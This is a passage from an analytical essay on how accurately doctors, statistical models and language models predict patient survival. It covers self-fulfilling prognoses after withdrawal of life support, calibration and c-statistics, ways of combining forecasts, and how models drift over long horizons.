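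1. A doctor estimates that a patient has a 5% chance of surviving.
2. She tells the family, and they agree to withdraw life support.
3. The patient dies.
4. A researcher compares the estimate with the death and counts it in the doctor's favour.
5. Other doctors see that patients of this kind nearly always die, and give the next one a low estimate too.

When doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have survived with continued treatment. Suppose 100 such patients each had a 20% chance of surviving if treatment continued, so the doctor's estimate of 5% is a quarter of the true figure. If all of them receive full treatment, 20 survive, her error is obvious, and her Brier score is 0.18. If doctors withdraw life support from 90 of them, chosen without regard to their true prospects, about two of the remaining ten survive. That is 2% of the whole group, so her 5% estimate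 looks slightly too high, and her Brier score improves to 0.02.

*Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* (Rocker, Cook and colleagues, 2004) followed 851 patients on ventilators in 15 hospitals. Every day, a doctor and a nurse estimated each patient's chance of leaving intensive care alive. When doctors put the chance below 10%, staff were more likely to withdraw ventilation, dialysis and drugs that support blood pressure. These low estimates also predicted death more strongly than illness severity did.

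The doctors may have caused some of those deaths, or they may have noticed signs that the severity scores missed. Two details favour the first explanation without proving it. Low estimates by nurses, who usually don't make the final decision about life support, did not independently predict death. And a doctor's low estimate made the most difference for patients with less severe organ failure, whose illness was less likely to kill them by itself. But a patient with a severe brain injury could also have little organ failure and a very poor outlook.

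Some of the estimates were too low even after the withdrawals. Doctors gave 341 patients less than a 10% chance of surviving at least once, but only 304 of all 851 patients died in intensive care, so at least 37 of the 341 (11%) must have survived. The number was higher if any of the patients who died never received such an estimate.

*Burying our mistakes* cites research showing that doctors tend to be too pessimistic about patients with severe brain injury, whereas in hospices they tend to be too optimistic. If doctors act on that pessimism, some patients who could have lived will die as predicted, so much of the bias won't show up in the death records.

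### After a cardiac arrest

The problem is most serious for patients who remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. Many die because doctors expect severe brain damage and withdraw life support. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that almost all deaths from brain injury among its German patients followed such a withdrawal. Doctors also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose outlook was still unclear.

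In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 1,431 patients at one American centre who had died after withdrawal of life support, organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts reviewed each case and independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if life support had continued.

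| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it this high | All experts thought it this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 64% of patients | 16% |
| 5% or more | 31% | 5% |
| 10% or more | 14% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure of 64% depends on a very low threshold and on the most hopeful expert. The experts agreed on a chance of at least 10% for only 18 patients. Still, for nearly half of the patients, they disagreed about whether the chance was at least 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the certainty that withdrawing life support seems to require.

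The experts' estimates may themselves be too low. They knew that the patients had died, and they had learned from records of cases in which earlier doctors had withdrawn life support. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outside experts, perhaps because they had learned from local deaths or were reluctant to question their colleagues.

More direct evidence comes from patients who stayed on life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after the arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, a third of them had a good outcome, meaning they could at least walk without help.

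Single warning signs were sometimes wrong. In the first week, certain eye reflexes were missing in five of the 29 tested patients who went on to do well. By the second week, they were missing in one of 33. When two or more different signs were bad within two weeks, no patient had a good outcome. This suggests that careful predictions of a poor outcome don't come true only because doctors withdraw life support. But with at most 33 good outcomes to test against, the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%. Goetze and colleagues also left out 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support early. Those patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients with poor outcomes. That makes bias less likely, but we can't know how the excluded patients would have fared.

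### Models that stay accurate while patients do worse

A statistical model can cause the same problem without anyone misjudging a patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to reduce the use of radiotherapy in patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating the wrong patients.

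Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's score. Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. If everyone gets radiotherapy, 40 of the fast-tumour patients and 60 of the slow-tumour patients are alive after six months. Without it, the number alive would fall to 20 for fast tumours and still be 60 for slow ones. The next table compares this model with one that helps patients. The second model identifies 100 people with a 40% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk, and doctors then give the higher-risk group a drug that halves their risk.

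| | Radiotherapy model | Heart attack model |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic before use | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| c-statistic after use | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Effect on patients | 20 more deaths | 20 fewer heart attacks |

The harmful model now ranks patients better because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the groups, while the helpful model ranks them worse because treatment has narrowed it. A hospital that chose models by their c-statistics would keep the harmful model and drop the helpful one.

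Checking calibration would show that outcomes had changed, but not whether they had improved. The first model still predicts 40% survival for patients of whom 20% now survive, and the second still predicts a 40% risk for people whose risk is now 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not improved any treatment decisions. If the forecast for each group matched the outcomes at both times, the outcomes didn't change. Either doctors treated the patients as before, or the new treatment made no difference.

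The proofs cover a simple case, in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. Real hospitals are more complicated, but there too a prediction's accuracy doesn't show whether acting on it was wise. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing that with randomised trials, giving only some clinicians access to the model and comparing patients' outcomes.

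Another approach is to ask for a separate prediction under each treatment. In *ICU physicians' and internists' survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission*, doctors estimated each of 201 patients' chances of survival with intensive care and with care on an ordinary ward. Patients whom doctors expected to gain more from intensive care were more likely to get it, particularly when the intensive care doctors expected the gain. Yet those doctors ranked patients by their survival with intensive care less accurately than the internists did (c-statistic 0.63 against 0.76). Paired predictions show how much benefit a doctor expects from treatment, which a single prediction leaves out. But each patient receives only one kind of care, so researchers can check only one prediction in each pair.

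## Doctors against statistical models, and the two combined

Henderson and Keiding's lung cancer model made serious errors about as often as the doctors did when predicting a single date of death for each patient. Most models instead give probabilities, which researchers have compared with doctors' predictions for thousands of patients.

### Building and testing a model

To build a prognostic model, a statistician starts with patients whose outcomes she already knows. She chooses some facts recorded at the outset, called predictors, and a computer finds the weight for each one that best fits who lived and who died. An invented model for the chance of dying within a month might look like this:

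score = −1.5 + 0.8 (if no appetite) + 1.2 (if mostly in bed) + 0.5 (if breathless at rest)

chance of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A patient with none of these signs scores −1.5, which means an 18% chance of dying. A patient who has no appetite and stays mostly in bed scores 0.5, which means a 62% chance. A patient with all three signs has a 73% chance.

A model's weights fit the patients used to build it better than they fit other patients, because some of the pattern in any group is due to chance. Barboi, Tzavelis and Muhammad (2022), in *Comparison of Severity of Illness Scores and Artificial Intelligence Models*, describe the usual safeguard, which is to fit the model on one set of patients, adjust its settings on another, and measure its accuracy on a third. A stricter check, called external validation, tests the model on patients from somewhere else.

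SUPPORT, the American hospital project whose doctors gave accurate average probabilities, also built a statistical model. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) used data on 4,301 seriously ill adults in five hospitals. The model predicted survival from diagnosis, age, days already in hospital, whether the patient had cancer, neurological function and 11 physiological measurements taken on the third day. Its c-statistic for surviving 180 days was 0.79 in these patients and 0.78 in a later group, so it had hardly overfitted. More flexible models can lose much more on new patients. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* describes a model for five-year survival that scored 0.906 in internal tests and 0.813 on outside patients.

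### Formulas usually match or beat experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement on questions such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole. The experts were not more accurate than the formulas in any of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) extended the comparison to 136 studies and found that the formula was almost always at least as accurate as the experts.

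Many of these results were ties. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. The experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. (Meehl's own figure is lower. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a 1996 preface that puts it at no more than 5%.)

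Formulas outperform experts in large part because they are consistent. A formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while an expert may weigh them differently from one day to the next. According to CogSci Summaries, which condenses a 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, the results were the same even when experts could use any information they liked.

The article allows that people sometimes beat formulas when they can reason from a sound theory or when they know a rare but decisive fact. Psychologists call the second case the broken-leg problem. A formula may predict very reliably that a man will go to the cinema on Tuesday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can do better.

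Doctors who predict survival have two unusually good chances to beat a statistical model. They understand fairly well how failing organs lead to death, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of parole violations. They also see things at the bedside that no model includes, such as a new bleed or a patient's decision to refuse antibiotics. Many of Meehl's studies gave the expert and the formula the same facts, but studies comparing doctors with prognostic models almost never do.

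### Doctors and models in hospital

*Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 12 studies of predictions made in the first 24 hours of intensive care. Across seven of them, the pooled c-statistic was 0.85 for doctors and 0.63 for scoring systems, which convert measurements such as blood pressure into a risk of death.

The size of that gap depends on which studies are included. Sinuff and colleagues also compared odds ratios, meaning the odds of death among patients predicted to die divided by the odds among those predicted to live. In the seven studies, the doctors' ratio was more than five times that of the scores (12.4 against 2.3). Across all 12, it was only about twice as high. The scores did unusually badly here compared with the c-statistics of 0.58 to 0.86 that Barboi and colleagues list for scores of this kind. Self-fulfilling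 predictions may also have raised the doctors' figure.

*Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models* (2013) covers the second to seventh days of intensive care. Its models used the severity of illness at admission and the pattern of organ failure after it. The table gives c-statistics from this study, the seven pooled studies and SUPPORT.

| Setting | Doctors | Model | Both |
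|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, first day | 0.85 | 0.63 | not tested |
| Intensive care, days 2 to 7 | 0.78–0.79 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.80–0.83 |
| SUPPORT, six months ahead | equal to the model | 0.78 | 0.82 |

In the second row, the doctors ranked patients better than the models did, but their Brier scores were about the same (0.15 to 0.18 for doctors and 0.16 to 0.18 for models), so the doctors were probably less well calibrated. This is consistent with SUPPORT, where the model ranked patients as well as the doctors did and was slightly better calibrated. In the intensive care study, combining the doctors' and models' predictions improved both the ranking and the Brier score, which fell to between 0.13 and 0.16. In SUPPORT, the combination also identified more of the patients who were very likely to live or very likely to die.

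### What the doctor's estimate already contains

Glare and colleagues tested how much a doctor's time estimate adds to recorded facts about the patient, using 15 such facts for 981 Italian patients with terminal cancer. Five of the facts helped predict survival: loss of appetite, breathlessness, blood transfusion, steroid treatment and the Karnofsky score, a scale from 0 to 100 of how well patients can look after themselves. The table shows how much of the variation in survival each set of predictors explained, with survival measured on a logarithmic scale.

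| Patients | Doctor's estimate | Recorded facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51% | 35% | 54% |
| Karnofsky score under 40 (sickest) | 46% | 25% | 50% |
| Karnofsky score 40 to 50 | 35% | 15% | 38% |
| Karnofsky score 60 or more | 24% | 8% | 27% |

The recorded facts added three percentage points to the share of variation explained by the doctor's estimate alone, while the estimate added 19 points to the share explained by the facts alone. The doctors had evidently already considered appetite, breathlessness and general condition, and had noticed other things as well. Their lead was proportionally largest among the healthiest patients, for whom the recorded facts explained very little.

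These figures measure the information in the doctors' estimates, not their accuracy as stated, because the regression corrects for the doctors' usual optimism. A patient who hears "three months" can't make that correction. Glare and colleagues calculated the percentages from the same patients they used to fit the weights, so even the three-point gain may be slightly too high.

### Four tools that did not beat clinicians

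*Prognostic tools or clinical predictions* (Stone, Vickerstaff and colleagues, 2021) tested four published tools on the PiPS2 patients, whose doctors and nurses had already made predictions. It compared each tool with the doctor's prediction, or with the nurse's if there was no doctor's. No tool predicted better than the clinicians.

The Palliative Prognostic Score sorts patients into three groups by their chance of living 30 days: over 70%, 30% to 70%, and under 30%. Clinicians' percentage estimates of survival can be sorted into the same three groups.

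| Chance of living 30 days | Alive at 30 days, grouped by the score | Alive at 30 days, grouped by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | 86.5% of 794 | 85.3% of 790 |
| 30% to 70% | 46.8% of 655 | 49.3% of 593 |
| Under 30% | 15.4% of 143 | 23.4% of 209 |

The c-statistic was 0.77 for the score and 0.76 for the clinicians, the latter calculated from the counts in the table. Even this near-tie makes the score look better than it should, because one of its six inputs is a clinician's own prediction of survival. The other five inputs (activity level, appetite, breathlessness and two blood counts) together added almost nothing, as one would expect from Glare and colleagues' regression.

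The Palliative Prognostic Index has no such input. It uses activity level, eating and drinking, breathlessness, swelling and delirium to predict whether a patient will live less than three weeks, three to six weeks, or longer. It was right for 54% of patients, and the clinicians were right for 62.5%.

The Palliative Performance Scale rates how active and alert a patient is, in steps of 10%. Its c-statistic was 0.76, so this single rating ranked patients about as well as the six-part score did. But survival at a given rating varied from place to place. Patients rated 30% lived a median of 20 days in PiPS2 and five days in an earlier study of Canadian hospice referrals. At 70%, the medians were 99 and 63 days. A hospice that used the Canadian survival times for the British patients would have ranked them well but predicted most of their deaths far too early.

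In other studies, the tools did better than doctors. Stone and colleagues cite one by Hui and colleagues, in which the Palliative Prognostic Score had a c-statistic of 0.64 and clinicians had 0.56, and another by Ermacora and colleagues, in which the score had a c-statistic of 0.82 and outperformed two doctors. Both studies used the score's full range of points instead of its three groups. Stone and colleagues object that nobody uses it that way at the bedside. This is a fair objection about usefulness, but the full range does show how much information the score contains.

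The choice of clinicians probably matters more. A tool that only matches the palliative care specialists in PiPS2 might predict survival much better than the doctors who referred patients to hospices in Chicago, but nobody has compared the two on the same patients.

### A good slope and a bad forecast

The fourth tool, the Feliu nomogram, gives each patient a probability of living 15, 30 and 60 days. It uses activity level, three blood tests and the time from first diagnosis to terminal illness. Stone and colleagues call it well calibrated because its calibration slope was 1.049, close to the ideal of 1.

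The slope measures whether the predicted differences between patients are the right size. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. It doesn't measure whether the overall level of risk is right, because Stone and colleagues calculated it with a Cox model, which estimates the group's shared hazard afresh from the new patients. If a tool overstated everyone's hazard by the same factor, the slope would still be 1.

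Something very close to that happened among the 1,432 patients with the necessary blood tests.

| Days ahead | Nomogram's median prediction | Clinicians' median prediction | Patients still alive | Nomogram with every hazard cut by 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 72.0% | 80% | 80.7% | 82% |
| 30 | 50.3% | 70% | 65.1% | 65% |
| 60 | 28.9% | 50% | 47.1% | 46% |

Three quarters of the patients had a predicted chance of 45% or less of surviving to 60 days, yet 47.1% of them were alive at that point. Stone and colleagues call the predicted and actual figures similar, which is too generous. A family told that the chance of survival was 29% would have prepared for a death that was much less likely than they thought.

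The last column is a recalculation. Cutting every patient's hazard by 38% means raising each survival probability to the power 0.62, and this one correction brings all three medians within about a percentage point of the truth. The nomogram was therefore miscalibrated in the opposite direction from many doctors. (The 38% comes from the same patients it corrects, so it would need testing on others.)

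### Why two forecasts can beat one

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 40% chance of dying, a model gives 80%, and the patient dies. The squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. If someone had averaged the forecasts instead, the result would have been 60%, with a squared error of 0.16. This always works out the same way:

squared error of the average forecast = average of the two squared errors − (half the gap between the forecasts)²

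Averaging therefore always does at least as well as picking one of the two forecasters at random, and the gain grows with their disagreement. It doesn't always beat the better forecaster. In this example, the model alone would have scored 0.04.

Over many patients, the combination is likely to beat both forecasters if they are about equally good and make different mistakes. SUPPORT's doctors and model met both conditions. A doctor sees the patient's face and knows what the family wants, while the model weighs 11 measurements the same way every time. Mistakes can also differ when one forecaster is weaker. In PiPS2, either the clinician or the Palliative Prognostic Index, but not both, was right for 35% of patients. The clinician was right in 62% of those cases, so following the index alone would have been a mistake, but ignoring it would have wasted information.

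Regression can do better than a plain average because it gives more weight to the better forecaster and corrects each one's usual bias. The combined intensive care models used regression, and their inputs included the average and highest of the doctor's daily estimates and how those estimates had changed.

Doctors' predictions can also be combined with one another. In *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, Winkler and Poses (1993) collected up to four probabilities for each patient, from doctors with different levels of expertise. All four types of doctor were reasonably well calibrated, but the more experienced ones did better overall because they were better at distinguishing patients who would survive from those who would not. The results improved on every measure as Winkler and Poses averaged two, three and then four probabilities.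 However, the best combination used only the probabilities from the two types of doctor who did best individually.

A simple formula accounts for the diminishing returns. If k forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and any two have errors with correlation ρ, then

squared error of the average / squared error of one forecaster = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

If doctors' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging two doctors' predictions cuts the squared error by 20% compared with using one, averaging four cuts it by 30%, and no number of doctors could cut it by more than 40%. Errors about the same patient are bound to be correlated, because events such as a sudden clot surprise every doctor. Doctors who trained together and read the same notes share other errors too. Adding a weaker third doctor to an average of two good ones can easily increase the error.

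### Machine learning against 74 oncologists

Newer models use hundreds of predictors and find combinations that a statistician would not have thought of. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a review from August 2026, found that predicting death was the most studied use of machine learning in that field. Few of these studies include doctors' predictions.

*Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) is an exception. The researchers built a model from the records of 28,484 patients at City of Hope, an American cancer centre. It used 493 predictors and 357 small decision trees, each designed to reduce the errors of those before it. For 20 months, the model ran without the oncologists seeing its results, while 74 oncologists and other clinicians answered the three-month surprise question for 2,041 patients whose cancer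 had spread.

The c-statistic was 0.81 for the model and 0.60 for the oncologists. Much of this gap arises because the oncologists could only answer yes or no, while the model gave every patient a score. For yes-or-no answers, the c-statistic is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals identified correctly. If the model's scores are also converted to yes or no, with the cutoff set so that it catches as many deaths as the oncologists did, its c-statistic is about 0.63.

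The model was still better. Each side caught about 30% of the deaths, but 60% of the patients flagged by the model died within three months, compared with 35% of those flagged by the oncologists. Two details of the study help explain this:

- The oncologists answered the question when they ordered a new treatment. They had probably stopped treating many of the patients they recognised as dying, so those easy cases never entered the comparison.
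- The model's advantage came largely from patients very close to death. Without visits in the last 36 days of life, the two would have been about equally precise.

The oncologists also rarely changed their minds. Among patients who started several treatments, the correct prediction changed for 155, but the oncologists changed theirs for only 31. Of the patients flagged by both an oncologist and the model, 69% died within three months, but these patients accounted for only an eighth of the deaths.

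This test used later patients from the centre that supplied the training data, with none from other centres, and it did not assess calibration. Both gaps are common. Barboi and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of machine learning in intensive care, covering 47 models. Seven studies tested a model on outside data, nine reported calibration, and half used records from a single Boston hospital. The models' c-statistics ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, but they were compared with severity scores, not doctors. *Application of machine learning prediction models for in-hospital mortality*, from October 2026, has the same design. Its models beat a standard organ-failure score among patients with sepsis and diabetes, using records from the same Boston hospital and no outside data.

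The same model can perform differently in different outside groups. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Outcomes in Spinal Metastasis* lists several outside tests of a model for patients whose cancer has spread to the spine. The model's c-statistic for 90-day survival was 0.84 in one group and 0.72 in another. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* describes a kidney cancer model that was built on data from 71,414 American patients and tested on 963 patients in China, but never compared with clinicians.

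Several medical centres have adopted a statistical model without waiting for such tests. The model is an index supplied by Epic, a medical records software company, and it predicts death within a year. In *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025) compared the index with another model in 1,399 patients with metastatic cancer, again without including doctors' predictions. They knew of no earlier independent check of the index.

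### Language models

A hospital needs thousands of its own records to train a model like City of Hope's, but a general-purpose language model can predict survival from just a description of the patient. The published tests mostly use GPT-3.5 and versions of GPT-4, which are several generations behind, so the tests are poor evidence of what current language models can do.

*Human Versus Machine in Survival Prediction for Metastatic Spinal Cord Compression* (Sharma, Masarwa and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few direct comparisons of doctors' survival predictions with other methods. It covered 100 patients in Nottingham whose cancer was pressing on the spinal cord. Oncologists had estimated survival when they referred the patients. Surgeons calculated the Tokuhashi score, a points system for cancer in the spine. ChatGPT-4.5 first made a prediction based on the medical literature and then calculated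 the same score. Sharma and colleagues counted how often each method gave the right survival band (under six months, six to 12 months, or over a year).

| Method | Right band | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT using the Tokuhashi score | 53% | 0.64 |
| Surgeons using the Tokuhashi score | 49% | 0.64 |
| Oncologists | 47% | 0.71 |
| ChatGPT using the literature | 36% | 0.64 |

Always answering "under six months" would have been right 56% of the time, more often than any of them. The differences in the middle column were not statistically significant.

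The oncologists rank first in the last column, which is recalculated from the published counts. They recognised only about 30% of the patients who died within six months, because they overestimated survival, but they were the best at telling who would outlive whom. With so few patients, that lead could be luck. The oncologists also knew how each patient had responded to treatment, while ChatGPT and the surgeons had one summary slide.

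Calibration is a recurring weakness of the older language models. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict discharge within a day at one American hospital and transfer to intensive care at another, using 1,500 records from each. GPT-4 had c-statistics of 0.63 and 0.60, compared with 0.85 and 0.89 for models trained on each hospital's records. Unlike the language models' probabilities, those of the trained models closely matched the outcomes.

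When predicting intensive care transfers, GPT-3.5 ranked patients no better than chance (0.52). Its Brier score was still far better than GPT-4's (0.06 against 0.22), presumably because few patients needed a transfer and GPT-3.5 nearly always gave a low probability.

Poor calibration can sometimes be corrected. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* covers sepsis, stomach cancer and leukaemia. The language models' raw probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 100%, but after recalibration their Brier scores were about as good as those of the best conventional models. Recalibration requires a record of past predictions and outcomes, as it does for doctors' time bands.

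A model can identify most of the patients who will die and still be poor at telling them apart from those who will survive. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* reports that GPT identified about 94% of the intensive care patients who died in hospital, but only 22% of those who survived. It predicted death for most patients in both groups, and averaging the two percentages gives a c-statistic of 0.58.

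Other tests were more favourable. *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management* reports a c-statistic of 0.89 for GPT-4's predictions of death within 90 days of a stroke, compared with 0.70 and 0.77 for two models built for the purpose. The margin of error for GPT-4's score was wide, from 0.81 to 0.98, and the specialised models were tested on patients from outside their training data. GPT-4 gave survivors an average predicted risk of death of 31.5%, so its forecasts could only have been calibrated if about a third or more of all the patients had died.

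GPT-4 models also did better with probabilities than with lengths of time. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo predicted deaths fairly well from medical notes. Its estimates of how long patients would stay in intensive care were off by 1.1 days on average, the same error as guessing one fixed length of stay for every patient.

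Two comparisons of language models with specialists concern complications rather than survival. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* describes one in which GPT-4 predicted the need for a breathing tube about as well as specialists (0.82) and better than other doctors (0.66). In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, from September 2026, a language model was less likely than intensive care specialists to give false reassurance about a dangerous complication of brain haemorrhage. This was because it rarely called anyone low-risk, not because it ranked patients better.

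Language models can also lack the consistency that helped formulas beat experts in Meehl's studies. *GPT-based prediction of short-term survival following decompressive hemicraniectomy* tested versions of GPT-4 by asking three times whether each stroke patient would survive to leave hospital. The answers differed for 18% to 30% of patients, although the facts were identical. Averaging repeated answers should reduce this problem, for the same reason that averaging doctors' predictions does.

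### Giving doctors the model's answer

A hospital can combine the doctor's and the model's forecasts with a regression, or show the model's forecast to the doctor and let her decide. Results from FaceAge, a model that estimates biological age from a photograph of the face, suggest the second method can work. The ASCO Post's *AI model estimates biological age and predicts survival in patients with cancer* reports that doctors' c-statistic for patients having palliative radiotherapy rose from 0.74 to 0.80 when they had the model's estimate. eWeek's *FaceAge AI Tool Surpasses Doctors with 81% Accuracy in Cancer Survival Prediction* presents the tool as a rival to doctors, but the weakest human results it reports came from ten clinicians and researchers who judged 100 patients from photographs, which is not how doctors make a prognosis.

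In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 American oncologists to estimate survival for three invented lung cancer patients. The oncologists then saw a prediction said to come from an algorithm and estimated again. At first, 55% of the estimates were accurate, and that share rose by about 21 percentage points after the oncologists saw the prediction. The gain was 27 points when the algorithm gave a range of months, but only two when it compared the patient with the oncologist's other patients.

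There were no deaths to check, so a prediction counted as "accurate" if it differed by no more than a third from the median survival given by an adjusted version of a published index. The range supposedly from an algorithm was centred on the same median, so the experiment measured how far oncologists moved towards a number they had been shown. That would be a problem if the number were wrong, and the index is not an especially strong predictor. In *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, a model based on it had a c-statistic of 0.69 for one-year survival in advanced lung cancer, compared with 0.78 for a machine-learning model.

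The starting figure of 55% is well above the 20% to 35% of doctors' estimates that were accurate when researchers applied the same one-third criterion to actual deaths. Invented cases are tidier than real ones, but a median is also much easier to predict than one person's date of death, because it doesn't depend on that person's luck.

The oncologists' new estimates hardly affected what they would do. The share of cases in which they recommended palliative care changed by 0.7 percentage points, and the share in which they would discuss the patient's wishes for future care changed by 1.3 points.

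## Longer horizons and changing treatment

Most of the predictions so far covered days, weeks or months. Men with early prostate cancer need a much longer forecast. The disease usually grows slowly, so surgery or radiotherapy mainly helps men who would otherwise live long enough to die of it. Before offering treatment, doctors therefore often ask whether a man is likely to live another ten years.

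### Ten-year estimates by doctors

In *Clinicians are poor raters of life-expectancy before radical prostatectomy or definitive radiotherapy*, Walz, Gallina and colleagues (2007) tested doctors on this question using the records of 50 treated men. The men had all either lived more than ten years or died earlier without a relapse. Six senior urologists, ten trainees and three medical students read each man's age and other illnesses and answered yes or no.

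The raters' average c-statistic was 0.68. They predicted 23 deaths on average, and 20 occurred. These figures imply that they were right for 68% of the men, while answering "yes" every time would have been right for 60%. The students did as well as the senior urologists, who included both the best rater (0.78) and the worst (0.52).

In studies of six-month survival, clinicians' probability estimates had c-statistics of 0.74 to 0.78. *Improving Outcomes in Urological Surgery for the Elderly* reports that doctors' survival predictions become less accurate as the predicted event lies further ahead, which is called the horizon effect. But distance may not explain the whole gap between the six-month estimates and the urologists' predictions. A yes-or-no answer lowers the c-statistic, as it did for the City of Hope oncologists, and the urologists had only a written summary. Glare and colleagues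 found that estimates beyond six months stopped tracking survival, but one cannot extrapolate from this because their patients were close to death.

At ten years, doctors tend to be too pessimistic. In *The assessment of patient life-expectancy* (MacDonagh, Clarke and colleagues, 2005), 18 doctors estimated the chance of ten-year survival in 70 case descriptions. Their estimates averaged 10.8% lower than those from an actuarial calculation, which starts from the death rates of the general population. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 33.2% below the actuarial figure to 3.9% above it. *Predicting Life Expectancy in Men Diagnosed with Prostate Cancer* (Sammon, Abdollah and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the research and also found that doctors' ten-year predictions were generally pessimistic.

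Actuarial survival figures can be too low, though, for men who are fit enough for surgery. *Race/Ethnicity may be an Important Predictor of Life Expectancy* compares American life tables with actual survival after prostate surgery. Among white men, 86.7% were alive after ten years, compared with a predicted 80.0%. The gap was larger for Hispanic and Asian men, while the prediction for Black men was almost exact. The doctors' pessimism could therefore be worse than the actuarial comparison suggests. Walz's raters, however, were only slightly pessimistic on average when compared with real outcomes. The number of deaths they predicted ranged from 10 to 35, so which doctor a man saw mattered much more than the average bias.

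Some of the pessimism may come from overestimating how deadly the cancer is. In *Understanding of prognosis in non-metastatic prostate cancer* (2019), Thurtle, Jenkins and colleagues asked 190 clinicians about 12 invented patients. The clinicians' estimates of the risk of dying from prostate cancer within 15 years were 1.9 times those of a statistical model, and their estimates of how much treatment would improve survival were 5.4 times the model's. When they saw the model's figures, they were less inclined to recommend treatment. For one 75-year-old, their average likelihood of recommending it fell from 32.5% to 19.1%. Yet most of them said the figures were similar to what they had expected.

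Doctors are thus too optimistic about many dying patients and too pessimistic about many healthy ones, possibly because they pull their estimates towards the middle. Five of MacDonagh's 18 doctors did this, overestimating survival where it was poor and underestimating it where it was good.

Statistical models rank these patients somewhat better than doctors do. Sammon and colleagues found that the models had c-statistics of 0.65 to 0.84, but doubted that they improved on free government life tables. One model, in *Successful external validation of a model to predict other cause mortality*, combines a life table with a patient's other illnesses. Among 2,898 men, it was well calibrated and had a c-statistic of 0.724 at ten years and 0.726 at fifteen.

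The extra five years did not make the ranking any worse. This is not very surprising, because age is a strong predictor of death, and a man of 75 will always be older than a man of 60. When models that look ten years ahead fail, they more often give probabilities that are too high or too low, while still ranking people correctly, than lose the signal altogether. Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine* that errors compound as the horizon lengthens, until they overwhelm any signal, and that may be true eventually.

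### How a good model loses its calibration

The invented model, for example, gave three patients chances of 18%, 62% and 73% of dying within a month. If a new treatment halves every patient's odds of dying, the true chances fall to 10%, 45% and 58%, but the model still gives the old figures because its weights have not changed. Its c-statistic would hardly change, since the patients' order of risk is the same.

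A change in the patients can have the same effect. If a hospital starts admitting people earlier in their illness, its patients with no appetite may be less ill than the ones it used to admit. The general level of risk, or baseline hazard, can also fall for reasons nobody recorded, such as better nursing or cleaner air.

Long forecasts are especially vulnerable to these changes because a complete ten-year survival figure can only come from people diagnosed at least ten years ago. *Survival Trend in Individuals With De Novo Metastatic Prostate Cancer* reports that 9% of men diagnosed in 2008 with prostate cancer that had already spread were alive ten years later, and estimates that 18% of men diagnosed in 2020 will be. A doctor who quoted the 2008 figure to a man diagnosed in 2020 would have given him half the estimated chance of living ten years. The 18% comes from a model, since ten years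 have not yet passed since 2020. New drugs can also change the shape of a survival curve, as immunotherapy did for melanoma.

### Heart attacks and strokes

In 2013, American guidelines adopted the pooled cohort equations (PCE), which estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Doctors used the result to decide who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The American Heart Association introduced a replacement called PREVENT in 2023.

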